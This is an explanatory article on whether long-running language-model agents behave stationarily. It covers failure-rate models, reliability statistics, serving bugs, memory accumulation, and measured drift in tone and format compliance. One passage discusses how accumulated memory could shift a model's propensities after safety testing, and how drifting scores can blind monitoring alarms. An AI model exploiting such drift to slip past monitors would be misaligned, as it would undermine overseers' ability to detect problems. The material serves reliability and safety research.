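# Behavioural stationarity in long-running language-model agents and the monitoring of representational stability

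## What does it mean to treat an agent as stationary?

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program trained to continue text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Many agents finish within minutes, but persistent agents work for days or months, take thousands of steps, and carry notes, files and conversation history from each step to the next. The organisation that deploys a persistent agent usually tests it at the start and relies on the result from then on. That reliance makes sense only if the agent's behaviour is what statisticians call stationary, with the same statistics on day ninety as on day one.

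### What an agent consists of

The weights of a language model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and the organisation that serves the model (the provider) then normally freezes them, so conversations don't change them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a model as a stateless function that maps a prompt $x$ to a probability distribution over continuations and starts from scratch on every call. The output is a random draw from that distribution, so the same question can get two different answers.

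A function that keeps nothing between calls cannot work for a month on its own. It relies on surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, to keep its state. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when the run may stop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each prompt contains the history so far, so it grows with every step.

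A model's context is everything it reads in one call. The context has a maximum length, counted in tokens (word fragments of roughly four characters), and a long run will reach it. Before that happens, the harness compacts the history by replacing it with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes this summary itself. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues from the summary and the five most recently accessed files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is hard to tell which tokens later steps will need, and that removed text can be recovered only if the harness stored it. Many agents therefore also have an external memory, which consists of notes, files or database entries outside the context that the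 harness can load back in.

The agent's state at step $t$ can then be written as

$$S_t = (W, C_t, M_t, T_t, V_t)$$

where $W$ is the weights, $C_t$ the context, $M_t$ the external memory, $T_t$ the tools and whatever they currently return, and $V_t$ the serving set-up: sampling settings, hardware, the harness's own code and its standing instructions. Only the weights lack a subscript. The context changes at every step by design, and memory changes whenever the agent takes a note. Tools can change without anyone touching the agent, since, as Bolin notes, an external tool server may revise its list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

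### A definition

Let $q$ be a kind of task, say "reconcile this invoice", and let $b$ be some behaviour that an observer can record. Write $P_t(b \mid q)$ for the probability that the agent shows behaviour $b$ when a task of kind $q$ reaches it at step $t$. The agent is behaviourally stationary if

$$P_t(b \mid q) = P_{t+k}(b \mid q)$$

for every $t$, every $k$, and every $b$ and $q$ that the deployer cares about. Drift is a lasting breach of this equality.

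Whether an agent counts as stationary can depend on the choice of $b$. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) splits a run into the sequence of tools called, the arguments passed to each, and the final text, and finds that repeated runs agree much more on the sequence than on the arguments. An agent could easily be stationary in which tools it calls while the arguments it passes to them drift, and a deployer who logs only tool names would miss that drift.

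The probability in this definition is taken over many hypothetical runs, but a persistent agent has only one history. To estimate $P_t$, an observer must either pool neighbouring steps, which assumes that behaviour barely changes within the window, or copy the agent's state and run the copies many times. The definition is also weaker than strict stationarity, which requires the joint distribution of any block of steps to stay the same when the block shifts in time. For example, in one deployment 5% of runs might get every invoice wrong and the rest get none wrong, while in another every run gets a random 5% wrong. Both deployments have the same $P_t$ at every step, but the first contains a few agents that are unfit for use.

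### A fixed rule does not make behaviour stationary

An agent's behaviour can differ between step 1 and step 1,000 even if frozen weights and an unchanged harness keep the rule that produces the next step the same.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error from which it never recovers, such as deleting the only copy of a file, or writing a false figure into its notes and relying on it from then on. The probabilities governing each step are fixed, but the share of runs still free of such errors after $t$ steps is $0.99^t$, which is 90% after 10 steps, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100. If runs with these errors give wrong answers, the probability of a right answer keeps falling even though the agent's design has not changed since launch.

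A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on the present one. This chain is time-homogeneous but not stationary. It would be stationary only if the starting mix of states were one that the rule preserves, and the only such mix here is the one in which every run is spoiled. If a spoiled run has a 4% chance per step of repairing itself, the share of sound runs settles at 80% instead of falling to zero. It is 92% after 10 steps and 80% after 100. Such an agent drifts early and is stationary later, so a test on day one overstates its long-run quality.

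In the example, a run that is still sound always has a 1% chance of failing at the next step, but the share of runs that are still sound falls over time. Someone who monitored only the failure rate among sound runs would see no change, even as failed runs accumulated.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed almost exactly this model for real agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he used data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, on how success falls with the time a human would need for the task. A constant chance of failure per minute of human task time fitted about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time; for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026)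 compared three shapes of decline over 10,664 recorded runs and found that constant loss per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, accuracy mostly held until some critical length and then dropped. Because the study compared only three shapes, this supports the 1% example as a first approximation and not much more.

In February 2026, after the analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, Ord stopped treating the failure rate as constant and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that it seems to fall as a task proceeds. But Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same kind of curve can arise when the failure rate on each task stays constant. If half the tasks are hard and half easy, and each half has its own constant failure rate, successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half,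 so the combined curve flattens as if the rate were falling. Data on success by task length cannot distinguish the two cases, however much is collected.

Running the same task repeatedly can help, because how often its runs succeed or fail together can be used to estimate how much tasks differ in difficulty. With that correction, Zhao found no model in METR's data whose rate demonstrably falls. In the earlier of two data releases, the estimates for the five frontier models suggested a rising rate. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. This analysis assumes that an hour-long task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, which cannot be tested with these data.

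A single fixed percentage is also doubtful because "sound" is a very coarse description of a state. An agent with a short, clean context and an agent forty compactions later may both be sound but have quite different chances of failing next. The more of $S_t$ an analyst leaves out, the more a fixed rule will look like a changing one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a method for checking this. It sorts recorded steps into types such as planning, tool call and retry, and estimates the probability of moving between them. It then tests whether earlier steps still matter once the present type is known, and whether the predicted completion times match the real ones. If either test fails, the analyst should split the data before trusting the model. On 15 synthetic data sets with longer memory built in, the test for earlier steps detected the problem every time, while the completion-time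 test never did. The validation used only simulated and controlled runs, so whether real agents would pass is unknown.

### Four things that "drift" can mean

People use the word for several different events, and the response that suits one is often useless for another. It helps to write the agent's overall behaviour as an average over the tasks that arrive and the states it might be in:

$$P_t(b) = \sum_{q} \pi_t(q) \sum_{s} \mu_t(s \mid q)\, p_t(b \mid s, q)$$

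Here $\pi_t$ is the mix of tasks at step $t$, $\mu_t$ is the distribution of accumulated state (context, memory and the condition of the files and tools the agent works with), and $p_t$ is what the model and its serving set-up do with a given state and task.

Sometimes nothing in this formula has changed, and the apparent shift is random variation between runs. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a weekly test of 20 tasks can return 16 successes one week and 13 the next. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* uses repeated runs from an identical starting context, a design that shows how large this variation is. Without that baseline, an observer can't tell whether a drop of three tasks reflects a change in the agent.

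A change in $\pi_t$ is a change in the tasks that arrive. A support agent that handled refunds in January and receives legal complaints in March will have a lower success rate in March, though its performance on each kind of task may not have changed. If it has not, the agent is still stationary by the definition above. This distinction is harder to make in practice, because tasks rarely come labelled by kind and difficulty can shift within a label. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, reports that agents take on average 4.3 fewer steps per user request late in a session than early on, which it attributes to agents reusing earlier results. Anyone who sees such a decline in production would first have to rule out that later requests needed less work.

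Stationarity can also refer to the accumulated state, $\mu_t$, which is the meaning closest to the worry about persistent agents. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the process as $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t)$: a fixed update procedure $U$ combines the old memory with the latest session $H_t$ to make the new memory. One of their examples is a personal planner that keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it. The spoiled runs in the 1% example are also changes of this kind. Whether and how fast deployed agents change in this way has to be determined by experiment. The change need not be for the worse, since an agent whose notes make it better at its job is equally non-stationary. Some definitions of drift include decline. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), for example, defines agent drift as progressive degradation. The neutral sense is more useful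 because a deployer who tested the agent on day one also wants to know about improvement, if only because nobody has tested the changed agent.

The last meaning is a change in $p_t$, which happens when somebody alters the model or the way it is served. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product around the model were the cause, and that the weights and the programming interface were unaffected. One change altered the default reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. Another, by Anthropic's account, was an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt code quality in combination with other prompt changes. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, and Anthropic's engineers at first had trouble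 telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A change in $p_t$ can also remove a behaviour. Anthropic had added context resets to a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context filled. With Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, Anthropic found that the tendency was gone and the resets were no longer useful.

These causes interact. An agent that spends March on legal complaints fills its memory with legal notes and may then handle refunds differently in April, so a temporary change in tasks has become a lasting change in state. Running the same tasks on the long-running agent and a fresh copy, then comparing both with the results from launch, can partly separate the causes. If only the long-running agent has changed, its accumulated state is the likely cause. If the fresh copy has changed too, the model or its serving has probably changed.

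### Behaviour and representations

Researchers can measure a language model's internal states as well as its behaviour. For each token in the context, the model holds a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it back. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer are called activations. They represent the text up to that token, and the vector at the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token.

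A linear probe is a simple way to read a property off these vectors. A researcher collects activations from texts that have the property, for instance false statements, and from texts that lack it, then fits a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h + c$, that tends to be high for the first group and low for the second. The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the ordering of scores, so if a long context raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but an alarm set at a fixed threshold might go off constantly.

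Representational stability is the degree to which the same inputs keep the same positions, distances and meaning in this space over time. A model with frozen weights computes identical activations whenever it receives an identical complete context, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. But each token's vector depends on all the tokens before it, so the representation of a fixed question can change as the history before it grows, for example between step 10 and step 1,000.

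Behaviour and representations are linked, but either can change without the other. Activations can shift along directions that later layers barely use, without changing the answers. A provider can also replace the model with a retrained one that answers equally well, so that probes built on the old activations stop working without customers noticing any change. Conversely, raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, widens the spread of outputs but leaves the activations for any given text unchanged. A tool that begins returning out-of-date prices also makes the agent's work worse without altering how the model represents the original request, although the prices will affect later activations once they enter the context.

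This makes internal readings hard to interpret. If a probe's score rises over a long run, the agent may have changed in the way the probe was trained to detect, or the long context may have shifted the activations so that the probe is no longer accurate. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

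## Why are long-running agents usually treated as stationary?

People usually assume implicitly that a persistent agent is stationary when they make some other decision, such as freezing the weights, scoring the agent on fresh runs, pinning a model version or skipping a three-month test. Each of these decisions is sensible, but none of them establishes how the agent will behave on day ninety.

### Frozen weights

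The simplest reason is that the model stays the same, so the function that passed the tests is the one that runs in production. But by day ninety, a persistent agent may be running that function on contexts unlike any in the tests.

Text that the harness carries forward can change an agent's behaviour even within one task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks with two harnesses. One was a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. The other added a notepad that the model could write to and that the harness put back into the prompt at every turn. On the longer tasks, with the same weights, the notepad lowered Kimi K2.5's average score for partial completion from 0.85 to 0.71, and none of the ten models gained from it. The runs lasted at most 70 steps, so they do not show whether the effect grows over months.

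### Fresh starts and independent trials

Benchmarks normally reset the agent before every task. Khanal and colleagues gave each run its own copy of the files so that runs could not contaminate each other. That is good experimental practice, but it removes the accumulated state that distinguishes a persistent agent from a short-lived one. Benchmarks that let state build up, such as AgingBench and ContextEcho, are recent.

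Resetting also makes the arithmetic easy. The usual score, pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. A stricter score, pass^k, is the probability that all of $k$ attempts at the same task succeed. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Real results depart from this formula. Khanal and colleagues cite figures for GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where its pass@1 was 61% and its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was 25%. The formula gives 2%. Differences in task difficulty alone can produce such a gap. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%,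 so the formula gives a 12% chance of succeeding twice on a randomly chosen task, but the actual chance is 19%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that pass^k rises above $p^k$ whenever repeated attempts share a condition that affects their chance of success, such as the task's difficulty, a prompt template or the state of a cache. Shared infrastructure could have the same effect, so Zhao checked whether runs that METR launched in the same batch agreed more often than runs from different batches. They did not, but in simulations the check detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time.

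Statisticians can allow for differences between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of an average pass rate over $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's true success probability on a task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ between tasks. In the paper's example, a benchmark of 100 tasks with one attempt each has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at the same 100 tasks would reduce it to 2.6, and only more tasks would reduce it further.

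This calculation labels each outcome by scenario, task and attempt, but not by how long the agent had been running when the task arrived. The omission is deliberate, because the paper evaluates a fixed configuration and warns that its results apply only as far as the benchmark resembles deployment. The confidence interval therefore describes a persistent agent's performance only at the start of the agent's run.

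The notation can also mislead. A pass^8 of 25% describes eight fresh agents attempting one task, and no number of fresh attempts measures how one persistent agent performs on eight tasks in a row. Deployers of persistent agents want to know the latter, because a false note from the third task may cause errors in the last five.

### From short runs to long ones

Deployers often need to predict how agents will perform on runs longer than any they have tested, and assuming a constant failure rate makes this extrapolation simple. In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task an agent completes 99% of the time is then about one seventieth as long as the longest it completes half the time. METR estimated the 50% length for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes of human work, so the 99% length would be about 51 seconds.

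Nobody can check that figure against METR's data. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the data set is too small to measure task lengths confidently at success rates such as 95%. It is large enough at 80%, where task lengths are four to six times shorter than at 50%, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times shorter. Estimates for the high success rates that matter most in production therefore come from the constant-rate model, not from observation.

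Short tests extrapolate badly partly because they contain few chances to recover from mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding harness, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The paper also presents a simple model of recovery in which a clean run has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. A run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance per step of ending in failure and some chance $r$ of recovering.

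Suppose one agent never repairs its errors ($r = 0$) and another repairs them a quarter of the time ($r = 0.25$). After 10 steps, 95% of the first agent's runs have avoided failure, against 97% of the second's. After 100 steps, the figures are 11% and 64%. The second agent is several times as likely to get through 100 steps without failure, but a deployer would need more than a thousand 10-step runs of each agent to tell them apart reliably.

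Khanal and colleagues compared pass rates extrapolated from short tasks with actual results, using tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. They conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate implies. For example, Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks. If each task in the 30-to-120-minute group were equivalent to four short ones, it would be expected to pass 33.0% of them, but it passed 22.2%.

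The paper's full results are less one-sided, because eight of the ten models did better on that group of tasks than the same fourfold rule predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, passed 62.6% against a prediction of 29.5%. The factor of four is also arbitrary, since a task that takes an hour is far more than four times as long as one that takes under five minutes. A larger factor would make the predictions even lower.

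As tasks got longer in human time, average partial scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document work. Human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do, which probably explains much of the difference. Some document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* advises deployers to budget below the constant-rate estimate. That is prudent for software work, but whether the estimate is too high or too low seems to depend on the task, and deployers can find out only by measuring at the task length they care about.

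### Testing whether a constant-rate model fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits Markov chains to agent traces, the recorded steps of runs. This method also assumes constancy, because it pools counts of moves between step types across the whole run, which makes sense only if the probability of each move is the same at step 5 and step 500. The paper treats this assumption as something to test.

Its check on whether earlier steps still matter comes down to one number,

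$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of each model, $k$ is its number of free parameters, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the shorter and longer memory. A negative value means that the longer memory improves the fit by more than its extra parameters cost, so the simple chain is inadequate. The other check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares predicted and observed completion times by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The paper accepts the chain only if both checks pass.

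The procedure accepted all 30 synthetic data sets that came from a simple chain. In a separate test, chains fitted to half of the traces in each of seven synthetic collections predicted the share of runs in the other half that had succeeded by a given step to within 5.3 percentage points.

None of these synthetic data sets came from a chain whose probabilities changed during the run, although that is the failure a persistent agent is most likely to produce. The completion-time check also uses only successful runs, so it might not detect a slow rise in failures. A more direct test would estimate the step-to-step probabilities separately for early and late parts of long runs and compare them. That needs detailed records of real runs, but MAST, the public collection of agent failures on which the paper modelled its synthetic data, lacks the necessary step-level features.

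### Pinned versions

Providers often let customers request a specific model version so that they are not switched to a retrained model without notice. Other factors that affect the output can still change.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in its serving systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, while the model names stayed the same. On 5 August, a routing error began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. In late August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that did not belong, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word. New code for choosing tokens also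 exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next token.

The average error rate understates how much the routing error could affect a persistent agent. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so a session that started on the wrong server was likely to stay there. For a customer asking unrelated one-off questions, 0.8% meant roughly one answer in 125 came from a wrong server, but a long-running agent might have had almost none of its requests misrouted, or nearly all of them.

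Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. User reports were contradictory because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic then committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, so even the provider no longer relies on pre-release tests.

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 involved a fault that a test on fresh sessions could not have triggered. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on 26 March was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness deleted it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed it forgetting things, repeating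 itself and using tools oddly.

The bug got past code review, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The bug did not affect the programming interface, so pinning the model would not have helped anyone who ran it inside Claude Code. To hold the whole system fixed, a deployer also has to pin the harness and its instructions, and still can't pin the provider's servers.

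### The cost of long tests

By the time a three-month test of an agent ends, the provider may have released a successor. The standard way to save time is to run more agents for a shorter period. Suppose a deployer wants to know the risk of some unacceptable action within 90 days. Running 30 agents for 90 days gives 2,700 agent-days of evidence, and so does running 2,700 agents for one day. If the daily risk is constant, the two tests are equally informative. If either test produces no incidents, the deployer can then be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.11% a day, or roughly 10% over 90 days.

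Testing many agents briefly instead of a few for longer is valid in this way only if the risk of failure is the same on day sixty as on day one. If agents start to fail in the fifth week, when their memory has filled with stale notes, all 2,700 short runs could pass while most of the long ones fail.

Money is the smaller obstacle, at least for short runs of open models. Khanal and colleagues estimate that their 23,392 runs cost $80 to $120. Testing can also take less calendar time, because a deployer can feed an agent three months of recorded tasks back to back. Such a test covers the accumulation of context and memory, but it misses changes in the provider's servers and in the outside world during those months.

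### What rests on the assumption

Release evaluations are the clearest case of treating agents as stationary. A provider tests a model before release and publishes the results, and customers take them to describe the system they will run for months. But the results describe only the configuration tested, which usually has little or no accumulated state.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many safety cases would include a step of the form "in testing the model rarely attempted X, so it will rarely attempt X in deployment". Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, has argued that long-term memory could change a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do) after testing. Tests with an empty memory sample the model's behaviour in one kind of context. In deployment, the agent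 writes notes and later reads them, so a note that makes some bad behaviour more likely can affect every session that loads it, including other agents' sessions if they share the memory.

This argument is about what could happen and does not show how often it does. It matters most for safety cases that rely on the model having good propensities. A case that assumes the worst about the model's intentions and relies on outside safeguards is less affected, but those safeguards must still work as well in month three as they did in testing.

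Alarm thresholds depend on stationarity too. Suppose a deployer records a monitoring score during the first week and sets the alarm at the level that only 1% of normal readings exceed. If the scores follow a bell curve and later rise by one standard deviation for harmless reasons, the alarm goes off on 9% of normal readings, and staff will probably learn to ignore it. If the scores fall by one standard deviation, the alarm goes off on only 0.04% of normal readings, and a real problem has to be much larger to trigger it.

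### Where the assumption is reasonable

The assumption is close to true for many agents. An agent that starts every task with a fresh context and keeps no memory begins its thousandth task in the same state as its first, so it is stationary as long as the tasks, tools and serving also stay the same. Some deployers could get most of the benefit of stationarity by restarting the agent between tasks.

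Some evidence also suggests that drift levels off in short conversations. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 reading the same conversation. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2 7B. In one task, a user pressed the model for eight turns to break fixed rules about length and tone. In the other, the models played customers in τ-bench conversations. Each model's divergence fluctuated around a level and did not keep growing. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 cut the average divergence in the τ-bench conversations by 6% to 12%.

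Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, with a force that pulls the model back when it strays. Their evidence is a regression of the change in divergence on its current value,

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t,$$

in which a negative $b$ indicates a pull back towards the level $-a/b$. But if the divergence were only random noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one, and the regression would give $b = -1$. The fitted values without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, so for two of the three models the results look much like plain noise.

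Either reading supports stationarity over the length of these conversations. In a longer run, a real restoring force would give some reason to expect an agent to recover after a large disturbance, but noise around a flat level would not. GPT-4.1 was also given the same history as the tested model, so a shift that affected both alike would not show up. The conversations were about ten turns long, and the models carried no memory from one to the next.

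## Does an agent's behaviour change when its weights do not?

An agent's behaviour often changes while its weights stay fixed, though seldom in proportion to how long the agent has been running. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some agents with frozen weights changed their manner within a few steps, and others gave more and more wrong answers as their memory filled. A few hardly changed. The content of the context or memory usually explained the change better than its length did.

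### Tone and preferences in long coding sessions

Dongre and colleagues found that drift levels off, but their conversations lasted only about ten turns. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 much longer sessions that 29 people recorded during their own work with Claude Code or Codex. The sessions contain between 28 and 2,484 user turns, and one has 9,643 agent steps.

Asking an agent test questions during its work would change the work, because the questions and answers would enter its context. Ding and colleagues avoided this with snapshot tests. They copied a recorded session up to some step, gave the copy to a model with one question added, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. They could then ask the same question at steps 100 and 8,800 without either test affecting the other.

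Most of the analysis uses five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In a fresh chat, a model typically replies that it has no personal preferences. After a long coding session, the same model may choose Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (a committed, unhedged personal opinion) to 3 (the usual cautious reply).

Any long text might change the answers, so every snapshot had a control, in which the model read meaningless filler of the same length and with the same pattern of turns. The drift gap at step $t$ is

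$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(\bar J^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p} - \bar J^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p}\right)$$

where $P$ is the set of questions and $\bar J$ is the judge's average score for a question. A positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from its cautious manner more than the filler did.

The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on the 9,643-step session, at 12 points for nearly every model. The gap was at least 0.30, a tenth of the scale, for 17 of them. Some examples:

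| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model stayed cautious in both conditions, as Llama 3.3 did, or that it stated preferences freely even after the filler and so had little room to drift further, as Opus 4.1 did. The session came from Claude Code, so most of the 23 models were reading another model's transcript. The test measures how they respond to that history, which may differ from how they would change over a session of their own.

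The change is limited to the models' tone and their readiness to express preferences. Of the 22 models tested on questions with factual answers, such as the capital of France, 21 showed no gap. In the larger study of all 57 sessions, the models also kept answering questions about who they were in the usual way.

### An early shift that compaction does not undo

The gap appears early, and the agent's behaviour is roughly stationary afterwards. When Ding and colleagues sampled the first 1,500 steps more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but a gap of 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards.

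Shuffled transcripts and transcripts of unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real history did. This suggests that working transcripts in general cause the shift, rather than particular events in a session.

It also helps to explain why compaction had so little effect. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to +0.02). Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to count any change smaller than 0.08 as negligible. But the average gap in this part of the study was only 0.165, so the interval is consistent with compaction removing almost half of it. In the 9,643-step session, the snapshots were also taken 100 steps after each compaction. Sonnet 4.6 needs only about 25 steps to shift, so they could have missed a brief return to its earlier manner.

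The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Five judge models from different families scored the Sonnet 5 answers, and their average gaps ranged from −0.12 to +0.17. The judges agreed more on the ranking of models, and all five placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026, the researchers added three newer models, again with Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap in the study at +1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 had +0.16 and GPT-6 had +0.01. A deployer therefore can't assume that a newer model will be steadier, or that it will behave like its predecessor.

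### What the shift costs and what reverses it

Ding and colleagues also tested whether models keep following format instructions, which may matter more to deployers than a coding agent's favourite language. They told models to output a single command with no introduction and no formatting. Four Anthropic models obeyed 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler. Their typical answers were also 1.5 to 10 times as long, which costs money and can break software that expects a bare command.

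The increase in answer length did not track the drift gap. Opus 4.1 had almost no gap, but its answers were 7 to 10 times as long. Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest gaps and the smallest increase in length. A deployer who monitored only the models' stated preferences would have wrongly predicted which models' answers grew most. The increase disappeared when the instruction fixed the exact output, such as a single word or a given JSON object, and newer models mostly did well on strict formats.

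The accumulated context also helped. At 25 points in the long session, the researchers compared a model's next tool call with the one in the recording. Three models matched the recorded arguments better after reading the session itself than after reading a transcript of unrelated work. For Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.32 where the task stayed the same and 0.02 where it changed, so the researchers attribute it to file paths and error messages that the agent still needed. The result is fragile because many replies contained no usable tool call, and counting those as failures left the advantage statistically significant for only one of the three models.

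Ding and colleagues then tried to restore the original manner with a reminder of about 78 tokens, which told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a bare one-line command. On ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Irrelevant exchanges of the same shape, for example about unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any orderly interruption produces part of the effect. Much of the rest is unsurprising because the reminder more or less dictates the answer that the judge rewards. The experiment shows that the model still follows a recent instruction, but not that its behaviour in general has returned to what it was.

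The reminder improved compliance with output formats about as much as an irrelevant exchange did. After a long session, Sonnet 5 met four strict formats 82% of the time with neither, 90% with the reminder and 89% with the irrelevant exchange. The reminder's advantage over no reminder was 13 points immediately and 3 points after another 100 messages. Its effect on tone lasted through those 100 messages, so a deployer who checked only the tone would wrongly conclude that the format improvement had lasted too.

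### Errors that accumulate within a run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* measured how agents' accuracy changes as the number of steps grows. In three of its four artificial tasks, the agent receives a series of operations to carry out: updating account balances, tracking a variable through many assignments, or editing a short string. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and must call a tool to find each next node.

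On this chain task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two steps. With 16 steps, the best model succeeded a third of the time, and seven of the nine succeeded in at most 13% of runs. The models include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, so these success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the shape of the decline is more informative. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at eight steps. If the loss per step were constant, its success rate at 16 steps would be $0.87^2$, or 76%, but it was 13%. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, but even with so few runs, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large.

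In 21% of all runs, the model at least once produced output that the harness could not parse as a valid action. The share rose with the length of the task, but a constant risk per turn would have the same effect, so the rise does not show that agents become sloppier during a run. Some failures, like these, have little to do with reasoning, and a harness can detect them immediately.

The first mistake typically came about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recovered from it. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. The paper interprets this as a rising risk of error. But the average includes runs that have already gone wrong, so it would fall even if the risk for sound runs stayed constant, much as the share of sound runs falls in the 1% example. The rate of first errors among runs that are still sound would show whether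 the risk itself rises.

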